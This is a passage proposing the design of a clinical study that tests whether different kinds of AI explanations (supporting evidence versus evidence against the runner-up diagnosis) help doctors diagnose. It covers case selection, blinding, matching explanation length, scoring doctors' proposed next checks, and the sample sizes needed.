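The cases should have two leading diagnoses with similar probabilities and different treatments. Eight of the ten epilepsy cases were too easy to show whether an explanation helps. The classifier should be wrong in perhaps a third of the cases, and the runner-up should be right in some but not all of those. Doctors would probably see fewer errors in practice, so the researchers should report results for right and wrong predictions separately, then combine them in realistic proportions.

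The study would randomly assign doctors to see the prediction alone, with supporting evidence, or with evidence against the runner-up. All groups would see the same predictions and probabilities, which would avoid the problem in the radiology experiment. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* made a similar comparison, in which six ophthalmologists graded images for eye disease without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and an explanation. Three of the six had co-written the paper, so they knew what it was testing. Doctors in the proposed study shouldn't know which kind of explanation the researchers expect to do better.

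Both kinds of explanation should cite the same number of findings in about the same number of words. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had physicians compare answers without knowing which AI had written them, and checked afterwards whether longer answers did better. Matching the length in advance is safer because a longer explanation may also contain different evidence.

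To measure whether doctors can act on an explanation, researchers would ask each doctor to write down what to check next before making a final diagnosis. In some cases, they would plant an error in the record, such as leaving out the patient's sputum, and reveal it only to doctors who asked. Other experts would score the proposed checks without knowing which explanation each doctor had seen. *DiagLink* (2026) used two blinded experts to score the diagnoses and investigations of 12 physicians.

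Such a study would need many doctors. With about 25 radiologists in each group, Spitzer and colleagues could measure the difference between two formats only to within about 6.5 percentage points. If results varied as much in the new study, detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five would take roughly 90 doctors per group, or 270 for three groups. Fewer doctors would be needed if each saw all three formats, with different cases for each format, but they might then carry over what they learned from one format to the next.
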